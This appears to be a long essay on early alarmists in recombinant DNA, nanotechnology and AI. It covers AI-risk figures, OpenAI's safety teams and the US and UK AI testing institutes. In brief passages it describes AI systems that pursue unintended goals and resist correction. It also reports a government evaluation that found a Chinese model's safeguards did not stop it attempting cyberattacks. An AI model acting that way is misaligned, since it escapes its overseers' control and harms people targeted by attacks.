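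Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that the warming was steady and within what models had predicted. Zeke Hausfather, who had led the study of past projections, accepted that warming was speeding up but said most models already projected this as pollution fell. Other researchers calculated a much smaller effect from the shipping rule than Hansen did.

The disagreement about recent temperatures is therefore narrower than it looks, because Hansen's critics also expect rapid warming. They and Hansen disagree more about how much warming will follow in the long run. A few hot years can't settle that question, and Hansen's past projections don't justify trusting either side without looking at the evidence.

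### Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules

The biologists who had asked for rules on recombinant DNA also led the effort to loosen them. The NIH published its first major revision in December 1978, exempting some experiments and allowing others in less secure laboratories. It relaxed the rules again in 1980. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded but relaxed them further in 1982.

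By then, experiments had made it much less plausible that escaped *E. coli* would spread tumour-virus genes from person to person. Researchers in Britain, including Ephraim Anderson, had volunteers drink the laboratory strain, K-12, and found that it generally disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. That year biologists also discovered that most animal genes are interrupted by sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene usually could not make its protein.

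Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and resembles SV40, into K-12, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. They worked in a laboratory with the highest level of containment because nobody could be sure of the result. The living bacteria did not infect the mice. Injecting a virus that attacks bacteria, modified to carry two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, did infect some mice, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

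In *Nature* in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had covered all the risks. They had a point, since tests on one virus in one weak host can't show that every combination of genes is safe. But the experiments did address the danger that had led Robert Pollack to telephone Berg in 1971.

In half a century of genetic engineering, no recombinant organism is known to have escaped from a laboratory and caused an epidemic. The technology has done some harm. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial after doctors gave him a modified virus. But he died from a deliberate treatment, and the disputes of the 1970s had been about accidents that could reach the public. The Soviet Union's use of the technique in its weapons programme was potentially far worse, and the organizers of Asilomar had deliberately excluded weapons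 from the discussion.

### Exaggerated alarm or successful precaution

People who think the alarm was exaggerated, as James Watson came to, can point out that the imagined epidemic never came and that the rules delayed useful research. People who credit the precautions reply that successful rules would also produce a good safety record. They can also point to how careless laboratories had been. Fredrickson recalled researchers handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes, so the dispute may have prevented ordinary infections even if it prevented no epidemic.

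Events after 1978 help to choose between them. If strict containment alone had been preventing a disaster, accidents should have become more common as the NIH removed it and the number of experiments grew enormously. Nobody has reported such a rise, which suggests that most work with K-12 was safe from the start, as Watson believed. This does not make the original alarm unreasonable, because nobody had done the experiments in 1974, when the founders asked for a pause. Within about five years, they and their colleagues had much better evidence.

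So the institution judged the danger of escaping bacteria well, even though it had kept out critics such as Jonathan King and Ethan Signer. Those critics had mostly asked who bore the risks and who would own the technology. The safety record can't settle those questions, or Chargaff's objection that nobody had the right to create irreversible forms of life.

### Nanoparticles and replicators

The NNI did pay for research on risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2008 that in 2006 the agencies had counted $37.7 million, about 3 per cent of their $1.3 billion nanotechnology budget, as research on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety risks. It found that about 18 per cent of the $37.7 million had gone to projects that were not mainly about risk.

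In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) estimated that the National Science Foundation had committed about $10 million over four years to research on nanotechnology's wider effects on society, less than 0.4 per cent of the government's total spending on nanotechnology. By law, the Human Genome Project had to spend 5 per cent of its budget on comparable work.

It made sense to fund toxicity research, though the funding was arguably too small. Companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles, and researchers could expose cells or animals to the same particles and observe the effects. Vicki Colvin had mentioned asbestos when she asked Congress for safety tests in 2003, and later research supported the comparison. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found inflammation and scarring like that caused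 by asbestos. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

Bennett and Sarewitz note that after Bill Joy's essay, scientific critics kept self-replicating machines out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects. They suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that scientists could not accept Joy's call to give up some lines of research, so they rejected its premise that runaway replicators were possible: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." The reasoning they describe would be a mistake even if replicators are impossible, because whether they can be built doesn't depend on what research people are willing to give up.

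Some of the critics had better reasons, as Smalley's questions about reactions showed. With a limited budget, the NNI was also right to give particles already sold in shops priority over machines that nobody knew how to build, and so to leave replicators out of the toxicity programme. But it was neglectful to refuse even a modest feasibility study, which would have taken almost nothing from the research on particles.

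Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about which danger mattered most. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. A desktop factory could contain many fixed devices, each making small parts that larger devices would join. It could build another factory if someone gave it the instructions and materials, but it could not move about, feed on its surroundings or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban anything resembling a free-living replicator, though they expected few people to want one because it would be hard to build and of little use. They thought new weapons and an arms race were more likely dangers than runaway replicators.

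The field's best-known alarmist now thought the spread of molecular manufacturing was a more serious danger than self-replicating machines. But Congress had just left that danger out of the safety study in the Act of 2003, while keeping self-replicating machines in. The omission has not yet done any visible harm because nobody has built a molecular factory.

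## What became of the people who first warned about AI

Companies are building the kind of AI that alarmists described twenty years ago, whereas nobody has built Drexler's factory. Some of those alarmists run the companies. Early warnings came from two groups that seldom agreed. One feared loss of control, in which AI systems become more capable than people, pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. The other pointed to harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. People in both groups count as early alarmists because they spoke before governments set up their first institutes for testing advanced AI in late 2023.

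### Yudkowsky, from research to the public

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer with no degree, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. At first he hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years he was warning that it would be lethal unless researchers first learned how to give it the right goals. The effort to make AI follow human values is now a field called alignment, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to his work. Many of its leading researchers credit his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. Academics mostly kept their distance. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

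Yudkowsky had more influence on entrepreneurs, though rarely the kind he wanted. In 2010 he introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture fund soon backed the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered a disaster.

Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the main funder of work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He later wrote that the most important evidence about MIRI had been its lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He changed his mind after prominent people praised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and the first grants followed.

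| Recipient | Year | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | About $1 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | 2016 | About $5 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in return for the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

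Daniel Dewey, who handled these grants, wrote in 2017 that MIRI did not get more because its mathematical research had little support among AI researchers and so was unlikely to attract new people to the field. Dewey turned down an early alarmist and gave his reasons in writing, which nobody did for Drexler. The decision limited MIRI's growth but did not threaten its survival. Open Philanthropy gave it another $7.7 million in 2020, and a single cryptocurrency donor gave about twice that in 2021.

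In early 2024 MIRI announced that alignment research, its own programme, was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on policy and the public. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentary by a sympathetic outsider, sums up the new aim as stopping research on human-level AI altogether, although MIRI expected to fail.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley the following February, after decades of treating public persuasion as a distraction. By September 2026 Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was already campaigning against the power of technology billionaires, so the meeting may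 have had little effect on him. Still, a senator was now proposing what Yudkowsky wanted most. Even at the height of his influence in Washington, Drexler had asked Congress for much less and did not get it.

### Bostrom's institute and Russell's chair

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He had already popularized the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and, according to Transformer, part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

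The institute's end resembled that of the AGGG. In its closing statement, the institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. It closed on 16 April 2024. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologized for a racist e-mail he wrote in 1996. The scandal can't have helped, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier. Nobody has produced evidence that the faculty objected to warnings about AI. Bostrom and his colleagues blamed bureaucracy, and their small, fast-moving group faced plenty of it because it answered to a traditional department.

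Oxford closed Bostrom's institute just as governments were starting to work on the subject it studied. By then, several of his former colleagues had moved to AI companies, think tanks or government, and the field no longer depended on the institute.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, began to speak publicly about loss of control in 2013. Many researchers in deep learning, the approach behind today's systems, dismissed him as belonging to an older school, but he kept his chair, founded his centre in 2016 and testified to the Senate in 2023. Yudkowsky had given similar warnings earlier, but universities and funders evidently gave more weight to Russell's textbook than to who had warned first.

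Yoshua Bengio's career suggests the same. Bengio, a founder of deep learning, played down the danger in the mid-2010s and publicly changed his mind in 2023. Later that year the British government chose him to chair an international scientific report on AI safety. No one who had been warning since the 2000s got a comparable post.

### Safety researchers who built the companies

Other early alarmists went to work for the people building AI. Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he recounts this history and expresses regret for his part in it. Dario Amodei, lead author of a 2016 paper on accidents that AI might cause, joined OpenAI. So did Christiano, who had written papers with researchers close to MIRI but came to think that ordinary machine-learning methods could probably make AI safe.

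There they worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. The researchers saw this as a step towards teaching human values to much stronger systems. It also turned a program that only continued text into an assistant people wanted to use. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without the training, though the small model had learned from labellers' preferences, which probably gave it an advantage in the comparison. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the technique.

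Amodei also led the training of GPT-3, partly on the grounds that useful safety research needed stronger models. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which he still runs. All three companies went on to build large language models and train them on human feedback, and the people who did this work at each company called it alignment research.

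Christiano disputes how much this mattered. He has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good sample conversations, and he told Ngo that he did not support the earlier decision to scale up GPT-2. Even so, it's hard to describe these people as sidelined when the problem is that they did so much of the work they had warned about.

Founding a company did not guarantee control of it. Shane Legg gave talks on the dangers of human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind. But when Ngo joined the company in 2018, Demis Hassabis had almost all the executive power, and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined to Ngo.

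### OpenAI's safety teams

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on its main alignment team in early 2023. That July, OpenAI announced a larger team, Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

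In November 2023 Sutskever and three other OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. They had the legal power to do it, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team, Superalignment, had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. In October 2024 it dissolved a team that studied readiness for human-level AI, and in February 2026 it dissolved a small "mission alignment" team.

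OpenAI's management made all of these decisions, but the teams' leaders had other offers. Jan Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company. They had lost power over OpenAI's agenda, but in this industry a well-known safety researcher can find a new post and budget within weeks.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, reviews OpenAI's internal battles and finds that the safety side won only two. One was Elon Musk's departure in 2018. The other was the defeat of a plan to free the company from its nonprofit's control, and that took pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general.

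On 9 September 2026 Christiano, an early alarmist, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that says it controls OpenAI. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a news report republished by Ammon News, gave him that label, and he did little to discourage it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), issued the day he joined, he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He did not think any part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

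The seat comes with some power. Commenters on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a copy of the statement on the forum LessWrong, quoted a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model. One objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. Another pointed out that nine people, including Altman, had been sitting on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, so the nonprofit's board was largely overseeing its own members. Christiano and the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board.

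A critic once affiliated with OpenAI thought Christiano had in effect agreed to stop speaking frankly about it. Somebody else replied that the field needs both insiders who give up speaking publicly and outsiders who still do. Jacob Coxon had become such an outsider the day before Christiano's appointment, when he resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development.

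### The funder and the firebrand

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding several kinds of work, including projects of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. LessWrong, its main forum, had to look for other donors. Moskovitz cited his limited time and attention and the harm to his reputation.

He kept supporting the cause. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. The field's largest funder still shared the early alarmists' worry but stopped funding part of the community that had first taken it up. This looks like Gamson's preemption, but the two donors stopped funding other unusual causes at the same time, such as invertebrate welfare. A wish to avoid controversy explains all these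 cuts better than a wish to silence alarmists.

John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, learned about the danger from an article Yudkowsky wrote in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired him to direct public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, when people found podcast clips in which he had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. He now runs his own campaign group.

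He is weak evidence for the complaint that the field drops its radicals, because he was not an early alarmist and the center objected to a call for arson, whatever he meant by it. The center's leaders had organized a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, which made the center's caution look sensible.

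### Timnit Gebru and Google

The clearest refusal happened to Timnit Gebru, who warned about harms AI was already causing. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time. Google hired Gebru that year, and she led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

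In 2020 Timnit Gebru wrote a paper with Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever larger language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from more text than anyone can check, and produce writing so fluent that readers assume the models understand it. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

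Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. That would be an ordinary reason to ask for revisions, but it doesn't explain an order to withdraw a paper that academic reviewers were already considering and went on to accept. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

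Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but her co-author Emily Bender kept her professorship at the University of Washington. Several Google researchers also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 without harming their careers. That paper used hypothetical examples such as a cleaning robot, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" criticized a technology that Google had already built into its search engine. Companies seem to tolerate warnings about systems that nobody has built much better than criticism of their own products.

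Gebru wanted to do critical research inside a company that could act on it. After losing her position at Google, she founded an independent institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. This was more than Drexler's supporters ever had, but far less than Google spends.

Companies acted on some of Gebru's concerns. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, though the timing probably had more to do with the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Anthropic's first papers on making chatbots "harmless" dealt largely with offensive and biased answers. Ngo sees this as political censorship presented as safety. Gebru might reasonably object that a politer chatbot does nothing about energy use or the power of the companies that own it. She has also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from what those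 companies are doing now, so the two groups of alarmists have competed for attention while criticizing the same firms.

### Radicals dropped, or alarmists in charge

These careers can be read as a defeat for the radicals, whose moderate allies took the posts. Yudkowsky has a campaign, Bostrom lost his institute and Gebru lost her job, while Christiano has a board seat and Amodei has a company. The same careers can also be read as the most success early alarmists have ever had. Berg shaped the rules for recombinant DNA and Bolin chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but unlike Amodei, neither controlled what he had warned about.

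Christiano is considered a moderate, even though he sees a 15 per cent chance of losing control of AI within three years. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, but they differ more in what they ask for. Yudkowsky wants AI companies to stop, while Christiano wants them to improve and has been willing to work for one. Similarly, in the debate over recombinant DNA, biologists could call for stricter containment and still join the committee, but they lost influence if they questioned who should decide. In AI, people could say almost anything about the danger and keep their influence, as long as they were willing to help build the technology.

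That makes the second reading less cheerful than it sounds. In a 2024 survey of 17 experts, reported by Transformer, the researcher Daniel Filan said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Ngo said in the same survey that outsiders can hardly tell sincere concern from a plan to gain power when both lead to the same behaviour.

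The founders argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Altman wrote something close to this to Musk in 2015, when Google was the rival to beat. Drexler had similarly argued in the 1980s that the dangers of nanotechnology were a reason for America and its allies to develop it first. But he had no laboratory, and nobody could test what the argument would lead to.

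Filan's comparison with the oil industry is unfair in one respect, because burning oil warms the planet however conscientious the oilman is, whereas a careful developer might build a safer AI. But Ngo points out that while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT, its likeliest rivals also employed researchers who worried about safety and justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. That excuse fails when the rivals are making it too. Ngo thinks others could also have produced such models, since computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. The alarmists therefore probably brought the technology forward, though no one can measure by how much.

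Some of the researchers at OpenAI were co-opted. The company benefited from their reputations but hardly changed course. The term doesn't fit Amodei, who set much of that course himself.

### Ngo and Dai on what went wrong

Ngo blames the field's habit of justifying each step by its supposed marginal effect, since with enough ingenuity people could justify anything this way. His best example is the "overhang" argument: if chips pile up while software lags, a sudden advance in software would produce a dangerous leap, so it is safer to advance now and use up the spare chip capacity. Altman made this case to OpenAI's staff, and Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have created more spare capacity. Ngo also blames a reluctance to criticize powerful people. He found that he had once downvoted a post questioning the field's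 silence about AI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

He contrasts all this with the intellectual clarity of the early rationalists, and thinks funders should have given MIRI far more money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who helped invent the ideas behind cryptocurrency and belonged to the same early circle, rejected the contrast. He thinks people, including those at MIRI, are very bad at strategy and philosophy. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might include a single philosopher. Dai wrote that more money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to carry out that plan.

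Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from about 2013 that MIRI had not clearly retracted, and a former employee's recollection that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push. Ngo also argued that the plan would have done little harm if it failed, because its first step was to understand intelligence in theory, which is safer than spending heavily on systems nobody understood. But in his next post, Ngo referred to Dai's comment and wrote that MIRI had indeed been trying to build such an AI.

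Dai's point weakens the view that the field went wrong by sidelining its founders, because the founders also wanted to build AI and might have done it no better than OpenAI. Ngo's account is better documented on how particular people behaved after 2015, but it doesn't establish that franker people would have slowed anything down. The reply that lists OpenAI's battles addresses that problem. It suggests that recruiting matters more than courage if winning a dispute inside a company takes the support of half its staff and only one in twenty shares your fears.

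In the comments on *What just happened?*, one researcher recalled a retreat in early 2023 where his group discussed why language models were bad at acting on their own and how to fix it, for instance by giving them a place to write out intermediate steps. The ideas looked likely to make AI more capable, so the group did not publish them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI, is well known partly because he had worked there, and that few people would have heard of him if he had been more cautious and turned the job down.

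## Who controls the institutions that test and oversee AI

In April 2024, before Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new office that tested advanced models. A month earlier the news site VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors had paid for much of the research on AI risk. He still held the post in July 2026.

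An early alarmist therefore had a seat almost from the start, but what he could achieve there depended on who chose the director, set the budget and decided whether outsiders would see the results.

### Three names for one office

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's orders, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute relied on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The standards were voluntary, so the institute had never been able to limit anyone.

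ExecutiveGov reported that the office would remain in NIST with similar responsibilities, including testing for national security risks. But Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described a narrower mission, focused on national security rather than safety in general, and a new task of preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Looking for dangers in American products can conflict with defending their makers against foreign regulators. The NIH was in a similar position in the 1970s, when it funded the research that its own committee regulated.

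On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Within two weeks the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used the word for AI far more capable than people, but in Washington it now covers ordinary chatbots. Drexler saw the meaning of "nanotechnology" broadened in much the same way, though nobody seems to have chosen the new name for AI to keep Yudkowsky's question off the agenda. The name may still cause trouble for Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence but not all AI.

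### A director for four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to run the centre. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then at Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

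The Commerce Department's account doesn't mention the White House. An official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and her sources said Burns was still going through onboarding at the time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* agrees with the Post that the White House intervened, and attributes the decision partly to the White House's antipathy toward Anthropic.

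Burns was plainly sidelined, because he wanted the job and an identifiable actor took it away. But the officials objected to his former employer, and nobody has reported that they objected to anything he had said about danger. Christiano had publicly given much gloomier warnings and kept his post.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was not known for raising alarms, but he also left quickly, resigning in July after about three months. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one had given a reason for his resignation. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted both men, but the Commerce Department confirmed only a resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head,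 and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

### Results that stay inside the government

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Within a week the Commerce Department had deleted the web page describing the agreements without giving an explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

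Trump then signed an order on 2 June that gave part of AI testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Days later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, adds that some officials thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group.

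The officials reasonably feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker. That risk would justify leaving out methods and examples, but it is a weaker argument for withholding the conclusions, which users need in order to know what a model might do.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and argued that open findings help American researchers and companies (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted page and the loss of two directors. In September a coalition asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing new models, because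 Congress was writing a law on the same subject without seeing it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public needs some way to oversee the government's reviewers.

The halt had at least one exception. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a Chinese model. Khanna quotes the evaluation's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. So officials could allow publication when they wanted to, and these findings embarrassed a foreign competitor.

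The centre's results seem to have carried little weight inside the government. CAISI had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the administration restricted access to both. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. It concluded that the centre "isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined." The testers had a place in government and some of the best technical talent in Washington, but no federal agency or AI company had a legal duty to listen to them.

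### Ten million dollars and a line to the White House

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, a third of what Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI in 2017. A federal loan for modernizing technology brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. A House bill would raise the annual sum to $20 million, the most the committee's rules allow. It would also write the centre's duties into law, which would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish. Another draft bill would authorize $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

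In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), two former officials say that by November the centre's officials had instructions to report informally to a White House office.

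Critics of the move worry that political appointees could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders reply that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence over the Mythos decision while it sat two levels down in the Commerce Department, and the people who made that decision had access to the president. But by most accounts the same White House had already removed one director and stopped the reports. The centre began losing its independence months before the move and has yet to receive any extra money.

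The centre also has competition for the president's attention. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That is a wider range of people than Berg invited to Asilomar, though consultation does not give them a vote. Trump asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser and an ally of the industry, had joined that council earlier in the year.

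### Britain's institute

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers kept working on loss of control. The new agenda therefore hurt early alarmists like Gebru more than those like Christiano, because it dropped much of what she had warned about and kept most of what he had.

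Ministers control the British institute, and taxpayers fund it. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times as much as the centre. The two ratios are consistent once the American loan is counted, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

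Many people at the UK's AI Security Institute came from the AI companies they now examine. Geoffrey Irving, who had persuaded DeepMind to take language models seriously, joined as research director in 2024. Others have close ties to government. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

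Leung's two jobs are relevant to the American argument because UK AISI has kept publishing with an official that close to the head of government. In July 2026 it released results on the hacking abilities of two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those results are weak evidence of its independence, however. Both models are Chinese and anyone can download them, so the institute did not risk offending a company whose cooperation it needed.

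The companies' safety documents are better evidence. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute does the job better. It probably does, because it has many more people, but CAISI tests models in classified settings and may have found problems that can't be published. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, and a company that disliked its findings could stop giving it models to test before release.

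### Bengio's report and the UN panel

Two other bodies assess research on AI but do not test models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. Bengio picked the writers, who are independent experts. About thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, whose members commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

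The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve as individuals for three years. Candidates apply through an open call, the secretary-general recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews evidence every year and, like the IPCC, may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

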